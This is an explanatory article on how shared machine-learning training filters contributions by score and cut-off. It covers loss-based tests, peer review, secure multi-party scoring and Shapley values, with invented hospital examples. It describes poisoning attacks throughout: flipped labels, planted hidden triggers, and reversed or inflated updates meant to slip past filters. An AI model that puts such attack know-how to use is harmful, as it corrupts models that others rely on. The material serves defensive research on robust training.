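# Rejection thresholds and scoring rules for filtering contributions to shared machine learning models

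## Contributions, scores and cut-offs

A shared machine learning model is one that several parties help to train. Some supply training examples, while others run part of the training on their own machines and send in the result. A contribution is anything a party submits to help train the model, from one labelled photograph to a file of several gigabytes. The organiser often has little reason to trust the parties and no way to watch them work, so many systems filter contributions. The filter gives each contribution a numerical score and compares the score with a cut-off, or threshold, to determine whether the contribution may change the model.

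Malice is only one reason to filter contributions. In their work on measuring each party's share in a jointly trained model, Pejó, Biczók and Ács describe free riders, who benefit from the model without adding anything useful, and participants who poison it by sending false data or false parameters. They also mention well-meaning participants who made a mistake while preparing their data. The organiser sees only the contribution and has to guess how and why it was produced.

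### How training works

A model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training is a search for good values of those numbers. To guide the search, the organiser needs a measure of error on some set of examples; this is the loss, and lower is better. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that parameter moves. The training program nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, takes fresh examples and repeats. With $\theta$ for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for a small step size, one step is

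$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

A step is a list of changes, so someone else can compute it on data the organiser never sees and send the organiser the list, which is called an update. The loss is always measured on particular examples. A step that lowers the loss for one group of patients can raise it for another, which causes much of the trouble with filters.

### Three settings

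The oldest arrangement brings all the data to one place, according to a European Union (2025) briefing on federated learning. Each contribution is a training example, such as a scan with a diagnosis attached. The organiser can look at every example but often cannot tell whether the label is right. In *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe a contributor who relabels every apple as a banana but leaves the pictures unchanged. The finished model then labels apples as bananas.

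In federated learning, contributors train a shared model without sharing their data. A server sends the current model to each contributor (also called a client), which trains it on private data and sends back either the changed parameters or only the changes. The server combines these into a new model and sends that out again. According to the European Union briefing, the cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the model performs well enough, and some versions hold a vote on which local models to include, which is a form of filtering. The contributors may be a very large number of phones, each holding one person's data, or a few organisations with large archives.

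Cancer research has working examples of the second sort. Fred Hutch (2026), a cancer centre in Seattle, describes an alliance of four centres in which each trains the model on roughly 70% of its own de-identified records and keeps the other 30% for testing. NCI (2026), the US National Cancer Institute, is paying four institutions to combine small add-on modules that each has fine-tuned locally. The server in such a scheme cannot inspect the data or the training and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, has access only to the uploaded updates.

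In open training runs, the organiser picks the data and strangers supply the computing power. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that produced a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. The organiser did not control who registered or what hardware they used, and paid participants according to the value of their contributions. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model with 72 billion parameters, trained by at least 70 contributors, called peers. Each peer takes 30 training steps on data assigned to it, then submits a compressed pseudo-gradient, which is the difference between the parameters before and after those steps.

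Turnover in such runs can be heavy. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) logged 669 arrivals and 607 departures over 40 days in a run with 330 contributor nodes. But the organiser of an open run has one advantage over a group of hospitals, because it knows which data a peer was supposed to use and can test the peer's update on them.

### Six hospitals with different patients

Suppose six hospitals train a model together to diagnose heart disease. Hospitals A, B, C and D are general hospitals, and most of their patients are over fifty. Hospital E is a specialist centre for inherited heart disease, with mainly young patients whose scans look unlike those from the other hospitals. Hospital F wants the finished model but does no training. Each round it sends back the parameters it received with a little random noise added.

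Hospitals A to E are all honest, and their updates still disagree. This is the problem of uneven data, which the literature calls heterogeneous or non-IID data (for "not independent and identically distributed"). Zhang and colleagues sort it into four forms, and all four have obvious counterparts in medicine. Write $x$ for what the model gets as input and $y$ for the diagnosis:

- The inputs differ, $P(x)$: one hospital's patients are younger.
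- The diagnoses differ in frequency, $P(y)$: a specialist centre sees far more of one disease.
- The same diagnosis looks different, $P(x \mid y)$, because the hospitals own different scanners.
- The same scan gets a different label, $P(y \mid x)$, because two hospitals apply different diagnostic criteria.

Hospitals also differ in how much data they hold, and in practice these forms come mixed.

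Contributors' data can differ greatly. *Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) simulated four hospitals by splitting patient records by demographic traits such as age. The share of patients with heart disease ranged from 39% to 64% across the hospitals, and one hospital had 242 records while another had 83. Data can also vary widely within a single institution. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) treated care units, including an emergency department and a labour and delivery ward, as the contributors and found extreme variation in how often the outcome occurred.

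The effect of this on training is fairly well understood. Contributors begin each round with the same parameters, but each adjusts them to suit its own data, so honest updates point in different directions and their average may suit nobody especially well. *Uncertainty-Aware Federated Learning for Infant Movement Analysis* (2026) lists slower training and a worse shared model among the results. Filtering is also harder, because hospital E's unusual patients make its update unusual, and a poisoned update is unusual too. Pejó and colleagues concede that participants who judge each other's updates by their own data may be unable to tell a malicious update from a correct one that reflects a different population.

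### From submission to decision

A contribution arrives, the server or a validator computes a score, the score meets a cut-off, and one of four things follows: the contribution is in, it is out, it shrinks, or it counts for less. For updates, a single formula covers all four. Let $\Delta_i$ be the update from contributor $i$, meaning the parameters after local training minus the parameters before it, and let $w_i$ be the weight it gets:

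$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^{t} + \frac{\sum_i w_i \Delta_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

(*Covenant-72B* reverses the sign of the difference and then subtracts it, which is equivalent.) If every weight is 1, this is the plain average, the usual starting point in federated learning. A rejected contribution gets $w_i = 0$, and a doubtful contributor may get a weight between 0 and 1.

Shrinking, or clipping, shortens long updates without changing their weight. The server sets a maximum length $C$ and replaces any longer update with $\Delta_i \cdot C / \lVert \Delta_i \rVert$, which keeps its direction. According to Zhang and colleagues, this helps because contributors who plant hidden behaviour in a model tend to send large updates, but it also reduces performance somewhat because honest updates shrink too. Clipping would probably affect Hospital E, because the shared model is at first badly wrong about its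 patients and the honest update needed to correct it is likely to be long.

Training examples can go through the same steps. The organiser keeps an example, drops it, or lets it count for less in the loss.

Scores come in many forms, but one is enough to follow the hospitals through the filter. The server holds a validation set, a collection of test examples $V$, and measures how far the update lowers the loss on it:

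$$s_i = L_V(\theta) - L_V(\theta + \Delta_i)$$

A positive score means the model improved. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) proposes a filter of this kind, which discards updates that clearly raise the loss on the server's own data or fail to lower it. The argument for the filter assumes that the server's data resemble the honest contributors' pooled data, or at least that the difference between the two is small compared with the differences among those contributors' datasets.

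A server can also keep a running score for each contributor. In *AntiFLipper* (2025), a defence against deliberately wrong labels, the server keeps a trust value for each contributor. From the third round on, it records a violation whenever that value is below a set level, and later good rounds do not erase earlier violations. After six violations, the server permanently excludes the contributor. It weights the remaining contributors in proportion to their trust values. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) uses learned weights throughout. It sets a cut-off between accepted and rejected contributors, at a weight of 0.0001, only to count how many bad contributors the method caught.

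People often use "scoring rule" loosely for any formula that grades contributions, including the loss formula above. Statistics and economics use a narrower term, "proper scoring rule", for a payment formula under which reporting one's true belief gives the highest expected payment. The loss formula does not guarantee this, so an organiser who wants that property has to design for it.

### Four kinds of cut-off

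The simplest cut-off is a fixed value. In the Agora run, a newcomer downloads a saved copy of its part of the model, which is usually out of date. If the copy is more than three steps behind, Avraham and colleagues give the newcomer a weight of zero for 500 steps while it catches up. Everyone can know such a rule in advance, but its strictness can change with the setting. *AntiFLipper* uses a trust cut-off of 0.0005 in every experiment. That is a twentieth of an equal share of trust with 100 contributors but a hundredth with 20, which makes the cut-off five times as lenient in the smaller group.

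A cut-off can instead be a rank or a fixed share. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin and colleagues accepted at most 20 contributors per round and aimed to have slightly more than 20 competing. On average, 24.4 were active and 16.9 were accepted. Failed checks, poor quality and the limit on places each kept some out. A rank cut-off makes the size of the accepted group predictable, but it rejects good contributions when there are more of them than places, and it may accept poor ones when there are too few good ones.

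Other systems set the cut-off relative to the current batch. *Covenant-72B* does this for size, scaling each update relative to the median so that no single peer can dominate the sum. A relative cut-off can adjust as typical updates change during training. But the cut-off then depends on the contributors, and Zhang and colleagues warn that methods relying on an implicit majority fail once too many contributors are bad.

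Finally, the organiser can learn the cut-off from past data. In *SABRE-FL*, Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2025) trained a detector on a separate dataset to recognise updates that carry a hidden behaviour, then used it to filter new updates. A learned cut-off depends on new contributions, both honest and bad, resembling the old ones.

The hospital example can be continued with invented numbers. The server's validation set consists of typical patients from general hospitals. The fixed rule accepts any score of zero or more, the rank rule keeps the best four, and the batch rule requires at least half the median score, which is 0.00475 here. For the learned rule, suppose that every update known to be faulty in earlier projects scored below −0.005, so the server sets the cut-off there.

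| Hospital | Score | Fixed value | Rank | Relative to batch | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.012 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| B | 0.011 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| C | 0.010 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| D | 0.009 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| E (unusual patients) | −0.002 | reject | reject | reject | accept |
| F (no work done) | 0.000 | accept | reject | reject | accept |

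None of the four rules gets both E and F right, and no other cut-off would, because F scores higher than E and any cut-off low enough to accept E also accepts F. The problem is how the contributions are scored. Suppose E's update lowers the loss on patients like its own by 0.2, and the server rebuilds its validation set so that such patients make up a tenth of it. E's score becomes 0.9 × (−0.002) + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.018, while F's stays at zero, so a cut-off between the two scores accepts E and rejects F.

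That repair requires the organiser to know that hospital E's patients exist and to have some of their records, which federated learning is often used to avoid. Pejó and colleagues describe the same problem. An update from an unusual population should be tested on data from that population, but only the contributor has that data, and a contributor scoring its own update has a reason to inflate the score. Among other remedies, they suggest a public or jointly built test set that all participants accept as representative.

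### Two ways to be wrong

A false acceptance admits a harmful or worthless contribution, and a false rejection excludes a legitimate and useful one. In the table, the fixed rule makes both errors, accepting F and rejecting E. If the server gives contributions less weight instead of rejecting them, the errors vary in degree, and a hospital can lose most of its influence without being rejected. Even plain averaging by size can have this effect. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* warns that large contributors can outweigh small ones that know more about the rare outcome.

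Researchers often report these errors as recall, the share of bad contributors that the filter caught, and precision, the share of flagged contributors that were bad. False acceptances lower recall, and false rejections lower precision. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* treats precision as less critical in practice when most contributors are honest. That seems right for a thousand phones with similar data, because losing one honest phone barely affects the model. It is much less convincing for hospital E, because no other hospital can supply the information in E's data.

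Real projects can depend on very few sources. *Training Together, Diagnosing Better* (2025) describes a model that classifies microscope images from patients with collagen VI-related dystrophies, a group of rare inherited disorders, by the type of genetic fault that causes them. Its training data came from 90 patients at two sites in two countries. Rejecting either site's contributions would have left the model with data on patients from only one country.

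## Scoring a contribution by its effect on the model's performance

The most direct way to judge a contribution is for the organiser to measure how well the model does with and without it, and use the difference as the score. The loss score in the hospital example works this way. An early version of this method, from 2008, judged single emails.

### From spam filters to shared models

SpamBayes is a spam filter that learns from emails labelled as spam or legitimate. An organisation that regularly retrains it on incoming mail takes training examples from anyone who knows its address, including spammers. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) added spam full of ordinary words to the training set, and the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. When an attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified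 36% of legitimate mail.

Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each new email $Q$ before the filter may learn from it:

1. Draw 20 emails from the existing pool as a small training set $T$, and 50 as a validation set $V$.
2. Train one filter on $T$ and another on $T$ plus $Q$.
3. Count the mistakes each filter makes on $V$, and take the difference.
4. Do this for five separate draws and average the results.

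With $e$ for the number of mistakes, the impact of the email is

$$I(Q) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\left[e_{V_j}(T_j) - e_{V_j}(T_j \cup \{Q\})\right]$$

and the organiser discards $Q$ if the impact is strongly negative. The training sets are tiny for a good reason. One email among 10,000 would hardly change the filter, but one among 21 can.

Nelson and colleagues tested this on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the attack. Adding an attack message reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter recognised correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while adding ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. Any cut-off between the two numbers separates the groups perfectly. But 4.4 is a large drop for an honest training example to cause, since only about 25 of the 50 validation emails are legitimate. A cut-off at zero would have rejected some honest examples, even though it sounds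 like the natural choice.

Nelson and colleagues found that the test could not tell ordinary spam from the messages used in a narrower attack, which aims to block particular emails. For example, a contractor might send spam that mentions rivals' names and products so that the filter blocks their bids to a customer. The harm falls on an email that has not arrived yet, so it may not show in the validation set.

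Fang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, carried the idea over to federated learning. For each contributor $i$, the server computes the new shared model twice, once with the contributor's update ($\theta_A$) and once without it ($\theta_B$), and compares the two on a validation set. Error-rate-based rejection uses the difference in error rate $E$, and loss-based rejection uses the difference in loss $L$:

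$$\text{error impact}_i = E(\theta_A) - E(\theta_B), \qquad \text{loss impact}_i = L(\theta_A) - L(\theta_B)$$

The server removes the $c$ contributors with the highest impact, where $c$ is an upper limit, which the server must know in advance, on the number of bad contributors. Because the cut-off is by rank, the server removes $c$ contributors even when all of them are honest.

Fang and colleagues tested both filters on a model that classifies handwritten digits, with 100 contributors, 20 of them malicious, and 100 validation examples. They combined the filters with three rules for merging updates. Trimmed mean drops the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging, median takes the middle value, and Krum picks the single update that lies closest to its neighbours. The table gives the finished model's error rate. The Krum row uses an attack designed for Krum, and the other two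 rows use one designed for trimmed mean.

| Merging rule | No attack | Attack, no filter | Attack, error-rate filter | Attack, loss filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% |
| Median | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% |

Loss was the better measure, probably because the error rate on 100 examples changes only when an answer flips from right to wrong, while the loss also reflects smaller changes. With median aggregation, the error-rate filter left the model worse off than no filter, and so did the loss filter against the attack designed for Krum (20% error instead of 17%). Fang and colleagues attribute such cases to the removal of honest updates. They also warn that both filters make the model slower to adapt to new data, because updates from new data can look malicious.

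Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, had already taken a cheaper route, which is to add each update alone to the current model. Let $u$ be the gradient a contributor sends, $\gamma$ the step size and $f_r$ the loss on a few freshly drawn examples. The score is

$$\text{Score}(u, \theta) = f_r(\theta) - f_r(\theta - \gamma u) - \rho \lVert u \rVert^2$$

The first two terms are the estimated fall in loss, as in the hospital example. The last term penalizes the size of the update, and the constant $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. Xie and colleagues reason that a small faulty update does less harm and that honest updates can cancel it more easily. If $\rho$ is too large, the score depends too little on the loss and the server may accept harmful updates. The server drops the $b$ lowest-scoring of the $m$ updates and averages the rest. It draws the test examples only after all the updates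 have arrived, so nobody can fit an update to them.

In one experiment, 12 of 20 contributors sent gradients with the sign reversed, and Zeno was the only method tested that kept the model from collapsing. It used four images per round to compute the scores. Methods that compare updates with each other usually need an honest majority, but Zeno's mathematical guarantee needs only one honest contributor because the server scores updates on its own validation data. The guarantee assumes that the loss on those data equals, on average, the loss the organiser wants to reduce. Where contributors hold different data, the guarantee includes an error term that grows with the rejected share $b/m$ and that further training does not remove.

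The size penalty further lowers the score of hospital E, the specialist centre, whose long update already performs poorly on the server's typical patients. Hospital F, which does no work, still scores close to zero.

These three methods are now dated, but the test they share is still in use. Gauntlet, a scoring system for open training runs, includes a loss-based measure called LossScore.

### Contributors as reviewers

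All three methods need a server with trustworthy validation data. In federated learning the contributors have the data, so several later methods let them do the testing.

*BaFFLe* (Marson, Möllering and Karame, 2020) has contributors check the updated model on their own data and report whether they suspect poisoning. They check performance class by class, because an update that plants hidden behaviour can harm performance on one class while barely changing the overall average. On two image datasets, the method caught every attack with a false-positive rate below 5%. A rate just under 5% would still mean about five false alarms in every hundred checks of honest updates.

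Looking at the separate results behind an average score can also help unusual contributors, because a single average tends to hide how the model does on underrepresented groups. *FedVal* (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) aims to distinguish unusual updates that are good from those that are bad. It reports that accuracy on underrepresented labels rose from 32% to 53%, and that recall on underrepresented features, the share of such cases the model finds, rose from 19% to 50%.

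Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FedReview*, turned peer review into a full procedure. In most of their experiments there were 100 contributors. Each round the server picks 10 to train and another 10 to review, so nobody reviews their own work. Every reviewer adds each update to the current model and measures the loss on their own training data. The reviewer then has to guess how many of the updates are poisoned, and does so by counting unusually high losses. If $\ell_c$ is the loss for update $c$, the update counts as suspicious when

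$$\ell_c > \mu + k\sigma, \qquad \mu = \text{median}(\ell), \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\text{median}\left((\ell - \mu)^2\right)}$$

with $k = 1$. The medians keep a few enormous losses from distorting the picture. Each reviewer sends the server a count and a ranking. The server takes the median count, call it $n$, gives one vote against each of the $n$ worst updates in every ranking, and removes the $n$ updates with the most votes.

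Half of the losses lie at least $\sigma$ from the median by definition. If they are spread evenly on both sides, about a quarter of the updates exceed this cut-off even when every contributor is honest. With 10 updates, that means two or three rejections a round, which happens to suit an experiment in which 20% of the contributors are malicious.

In the main experiment, attackers reversed the average honest update, multiplied it by five and sent the result, and malicious reviewers submitted false rankings. The table shows the final model's accuracy on shopping records (Purchase-100), handwritten characters (EMNIST and FEMNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10).

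| | Purchase-100 | EMNIST | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 85.45% | 81.06% | 87.76% | 62.46% |
| FedReview, no attack | 85.70% | 80.45% | 87.80% | 62.56% |
| Plain average, attack | 0.35% | 2.13% | 10.00% | 3.41% |
| Trimmed mean, attack | 52.14% | 48.34% | 11.29% | 23.16% |
| FedReview, attack | 82.98% | 78.70% | 84.56% | 56.54% |

FedReview did far better than trimmed mean under attack and lost almost no performance without one. Zheng and colleagues think it may even help when there is no attack, by dropping low-quality honest updates. But the attack they tested was a large step in the wrong direction, which is about the easiest kind for a loss test to catch. Rejecting honest updates did no harm partly because the Purchase-100 examples were divided among contributors at random, so each rejected update had many near-substitutes. For contributors with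 uneven data, the researchers recommend that reviewers test on a sample with equal numbers from each class, and they report a drop of 2 to 4 percentage points in most settings. Balancing the classes doesn't help hospital E much, because its patients have the same diagnoses as other hospitals' patients but their scans look different.

Reviewers can be dishonest as well. Zheng and colleagues calculate that if 20% of contributors are malicious, at least half the reviewers are honest in more than 99% of rounds. With 10 reviewers drawn from 100 contributors, the chance of a malicious majority is about 0.4% per round. Over the 100 rounds of their experiments, the chance of at least one malicious majority is roughly one in three.

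### Scoring updates that nobody may see

Peer review puts contributors' privacy at risk, because reviewers receive other contributors' individual updates, and researchers have reconstructed private training data from such updates. Many federated systems therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined update to the server. Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejó (2025) point out in *Detect & Score* that this also rules out the usual scores, because the server can't see individual updates to test them.

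Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), in *SLVR*, keep the individual test and hide its ingredients. Each contributor splits its update and a small sample of its data into pieces that reveal nothing separately, and sends the pieces to different computing nodes. The nodes work out the scores jointly, using a technique called secure multi-party computation, and learn neither the updates nor the data as long as fewer than half of them are corrupt. The score of contributor $i$ on contributor $j$'s data is the gain in accuracy:

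$$s_i^j = \text{Acc}(\theta_i, D_j) - \text{Acc}(\theta, D_j)$$

Here $\theta$ is the current shared model, $\theta_i$ is that model after contributor $i$'s training, and $D_j$ is $j$'s sample. For $m_c$ expected malicious contributors, the system draws a committee of $2m_c + 1$ contributors for each update, which guarantees an honest majority. With 100 contributors, 10 of them malicious, the committee has 21 members. The nodes drop the five highest and five lowest scores, average the other 11, and keep the 90 updates with the best averages. An update must also be no larger than a set multiple of the median size. Trimming handles the usual case, in which a committee has two or three malicious members. In the worst case, with all 10 on one committee and voting together, five of their scores would remain among the 11.

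Choi and colleagues compared SLVR with four filters that check only the size or direction of updates. Against simple attacks, all five performed similarly, and SLVR was sometimes slightly behind. Against attackers who knew the filter and adapted to it, SLVR did much better on harder tasks. With 10% malicious contributors, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73% for SLVR and 29% for the best of the others. The test was severe because the experimenters let malicious committee members set their scores to the most extreme values possible.

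Another experiment tested how filters treat contributors with unusual data. It began with 100 contributors who all held handwritten digits. At intervals, 20 of them switched to photographs of house numbers, or 20 newcomers joined with such photographs. Two of the rival filters set their limits using a fixed public collection of handwritten digits, and they rejected every update computed on the photographs because those updates were much larger than the limit allowed. SLVR accepted enough of them for the model to learn both kinds of digit, since the committees now included people who held the new data. But Choi and colleagues had switched off SLVR's size limit for this experiment. They therefore showed robustness and adaptability with different versions of the filter, and the size limit that helps with robustness could well reject the newcomers' updates.

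Checking each contribution's effect on accuracy takes a lot of computing time. For 20 contributors and a mid-sized image model, the check took 3,471 seconds, or nearly an hour, over a simulated long-distance network, with only 10 validation examples from each committee member. At that rate, this check alone would take 20 days over 500 rounds. A real system would be faster, because the benchmark ran on one laptop and much of the work can run in parallel, but the paper still lists scale as a weakness.

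Xhemrishi and colleagues scored groups of contributors instead of testing each contributor individually. They built on Quality Inference, in which a random subset of contributors trains in each round and the server sees only the subset's combined effect. If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, everyone in it gains a point and everyone in the previous round loses one. If a round doesn't improve the model, its members lose a point. Good contributors gradually score higher than bad ones, provided there are enough rounds to average out the effect of who they were grouped with. For a small number of organisations that all train in every round, they form overlapping groups within the round and compare those. They found that this version performed better than another group-testing method both at detecting bad contributors and at scoring the rest.

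### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

A contribution's effect depends on what else is in the model, and a score has to settle what to compare with. Zeno adds one update to the current model. Fang and colleagues take one update away from the full set. The second approach is called leave-one-out. If $v(S)$ is the value of the model built from a set $S$ of contributors, and $N$ is the set of all of them, contributor $k$ scores

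$$\text{LOO}(k) = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{k\})$$

Suppose A and B hold identical data, worth 0.6 to the model, and C holds separate data worth 0.2. A second copy adds nothing, so all three together are worth 0.8. If A leaves, B still supplies the same data and the value stays at 0.8, so A scores zero. B scores zero for the same reason, and C scores 0.2. A cut-off just above zero rejects both copies of the most valuable data and leaves a model worth 0.2.

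The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this by averaging over every possible situation. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time in random order. Each gets credit for the value it adds on arrival, and its score is the average credit over all orders. As a formula for $K$ contributors:

$$\phi(k) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)}{\binom{K-1}{|S|}}$$

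A arrives before B in half of the orders and gets 0.6 each time. In the other half, B is already there and A gets nothing. A's average is therefore 0.3, and so is B's. C adds 0.2 in every order.

| Contributor | Added alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (same data as B) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B (same data as A) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C (separate data) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

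Only the Shapley scores add up to 0.8, the true value of the joint model. Mathematicians have proved that no other scoring method has this property along with three others: interchangeable contributors get equal scores, a contributor who never adds anything gets zero, and if the value is the sum of two measures, each contributor's score is the sum of its scores under those measures.

These properties are good for dividing a payment, but they don't make the Shapley value a safe basis for rejection. A contributor's score still falls as the number of copies of their data grows, though more slowly than under leave-one-out. If four contributors hold copies of the data worth 0.6, each gets 0.15, and a cut-off of 0.16 rejects all four and keeps C. With either score, an organiser can avoid rejecting every copy by removing one contributor at a time and scoring the rest again. Once A is removed, B's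 leave-one-out score rises from zero to 0.6.

Near-copies also occurred in the experiments by Fang and colleagues, where the attack on Krum used 20 almost identical malicious updates. Krum picks a single update, so when the server leaves one malicious update out, Krum can pick another that is nearly the same, and the resulting model barely changes. The measured impact of each malicious update is then close to zero. This probably explains part of why the loss filter performed poorly there, with an error rate of 58%.

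Shapley values take a lot of computation. Leave-one-out requires one model trained with every contributor and one without each contributor, so six hospitals need seven models. Exact Shapley values require a model for every possible subset of contributors, which means 64 models for six hospitals and more than a million for 20. At an hour per model, training the models for 20 hospitals one after another would take about 120 years.

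*On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejó, Biczók and colleagues, 2025) describes the shortcuts that practical versions take. In one, the server avoids retraining by keeping the updates from each round, combining them in different ways and testing the results. GTG-Shapley reduces the computation further. It skips any round in which the model hardly improved, samples some of the arrival orders, and stops following an order once further arrivals add almost nothing. Skipping rounds may miss most of the useful contribution from someone whose data matter mainly late in training, when each round brings little improvement.

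### The merging rule changes the score

Researchers usually develop contribution scores on the assumption that the server takes a plain average of the updates. Pejó and colleagues tested what happens when the server combines them differently. They simulated five contributors training an image model on CIFAR-10, with plain averaging and four alternatives. The alternatives were FedProx and FedNova, which deal with differences between honest contributors, and Krum and Zeno. They repeated every experiment 10 times and computed two scores, GTG-Shapley and one based on the angle between a contributor's update and the merged update. The second is a score that compares updates, but it makes a useful contrast.

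In the clearest experiment, they replaced some of the contributors' labels with random ones, increasing the fraction from none for the first contributor to all for the fifth. The five scores add up to 1, so equal scores would be 0.2 each.

| Share of random labels | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, plain average | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.197 | 0.218 | 0.189 |
| Shapley, Krum | 0.194 | 0.195 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.203 |
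| Angle, plain average | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| Angle, Krum | 0.188 | 0.190 | 0.192 | 0.219 | 0.212 |

The angle score ranks the contributors correctly under plain averaging but ranks the two worst highest under Krum. Krum's merged update is a single contributor's update, so the score under Krum measures similarity to whichever contributor Krum picked. The Shapley scores are poor under both rules. The contributor with 75% random labels comes first each time, and the differences between contributors' scores are smaller than the variation between repeats, which is mostly between 0.025 and 0.06.

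Pejó and colleagues conclude that the merging rule substantially distorts contribution scores, and they call the Shapley-type score highly sensitive to robust merging rules. Their figures support this for the angle score. For the Shapley score, their own significance tests find hardly any differences between merging rules, and the more worrying result is how noisy the score is under all of them. In a test with very uneven amounts of data, one contributor held 51% of all the examples. Its average Shapley score was the lowest of the five contributors under plain averaging (0.187) and the highest under FedProx (0.215). That difference may well be chance, but an organiser who trains once has to act on one set of scores, and a rule that keeps the best four could drop the largest contributor because of noise.

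This problem gets worse with more contributors. Most scores drift towards zero as the group grows, so a cut-off near zero ends up separating contributors largely by noise. Pejó and colleagues used only five contributors partly for this reason. They also showed that contributors can deliberately raise or lower these scores.

### Late, rare and combined effects

A performance score measures something the organiser wants, and a bad update raises the loss whether the cause is a mislabelled archive, a software fault or a deliberate attack. But the score covers only one moment and one set of test examples.

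Harm can build up without a sharp drop in performance in any one round. When Fang and colleagues attacked every round of training, the shared model's training error kept falling until the end but settled at a much worse level than it would have reached otherwise. A server checking only for a sudden rise in error would have missed the attack. Benefits can also be delayed. A model may need several rounds to handle a new group of patients well, and a filter that requires an immediate gain would reject their hospital's update in the first round. Equally good updates also tend to score lower in later rounds, because a model normally improves less with each round. An update that earns 0.01 in the fifth round might earn 0.001 in the fiftieth, and a fixed cut-off between the two would accept it early and reject it late.

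A random validation set can easily miss rare inputs. If one patient in 1,000 has a certain condition, about nine in ten random validation sets of 100 patients contain no such patient, and a hospital that improves the diagnosis of that condition gets no credit when scored on one of those sets. In the hospital example, hospital E's score turns positive once its kind of patient makes up only 1% of the validation set, but more than a third of random 100-patient samples from a population with that 1% would include none of them. Hidden behaviour triggered by a special signal in the input is even harder to find this way, since an honest validation set would not normally contain the signal.

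Some contributions help only in combination. For example, one clinic might send only scans of diseased hearts and another only scans of healthy hearts. Training on the first clinic's data alone pushes the model towards classifying everyone as ill, and training on the second's pushes it towards classifying everyone as well. Suppose either update alone makes the model worse by 0.1, but both together improve it by 0.4. A Zeno-style test gives each clinic −0.1, so a cut-off at zero rejects both. Leave-one-out gives each 0.5, and the Shapley value gives each 0.2. Leave-one-out therefore works here, although it failed for the two identical datasets, while testing each update alone fails. An organiser without enough computing power to calculate Shapley values could test pairs, but 100 contributors form 4,950 pairs, and testing them all would still miss any benefit that requires three contributors.

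## Scoring an update by comparing it with other updates

A performance test requires suitable test data and a separate run of the model for each contribution. A server that cannot meet both requirements can still compare the updates, which are lists of numbers, with one another and treat the unusual ones as suspect. The score measures how ordinary an update is, and an ordinary update may still be useless or harmful.

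Real updates contain thousands to billions of numbers, but to keep the arithmetic easy to follow, suppose the six hospitals' model has only two parameters. An intruder, X, has joined through a stolen account. Hospitals A to D send similar updates. E's update differs because its patients are different, F sends a little noise, and X sends a long update that points in the opposite direction from the general hospitals' updates. The last two columns hold scores calculated over the next few pages.

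| Contributor | Update | Size | Krum score (low is good) | FLTrust score (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 2) | 3.61 | 7 | 0.998 |
| B | (4, 2) | 4.47 | 5 | 0.984 |
| C | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 7 | 0.990 |
| D | (5, 3) | 5.83 | 11 | 0.995 |
| E (unusual patients) | (−3, 7) | 7.62 | 173 | 0.236 |
| F (no work done) | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.14 | 50 | 0.141 |
| X (intruder) | (−12, −9) | 15.00 | 909 | 0 |

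The plain average of the seven updates is (0.01, 1.13). Without X it would be (2.02, 2.82), so X alone cancels almost all of the change to the first parameter.

### A limit on size

The simplest check is a maximum size $B$ for every update:

$$\lVert \Delta_i \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k \Delta_i[k]^2} \le B$$

Some systems limit the largest absolute value in the update, $\lVert \Delta_i \rVert_\infty$, instead of the update's length. The server can discard an update that exceeds the limit or shrink it to fit. Either way, a lone attacker can no longer outweigh 29 honest contributors by sending an update 30 times as long as theirs.

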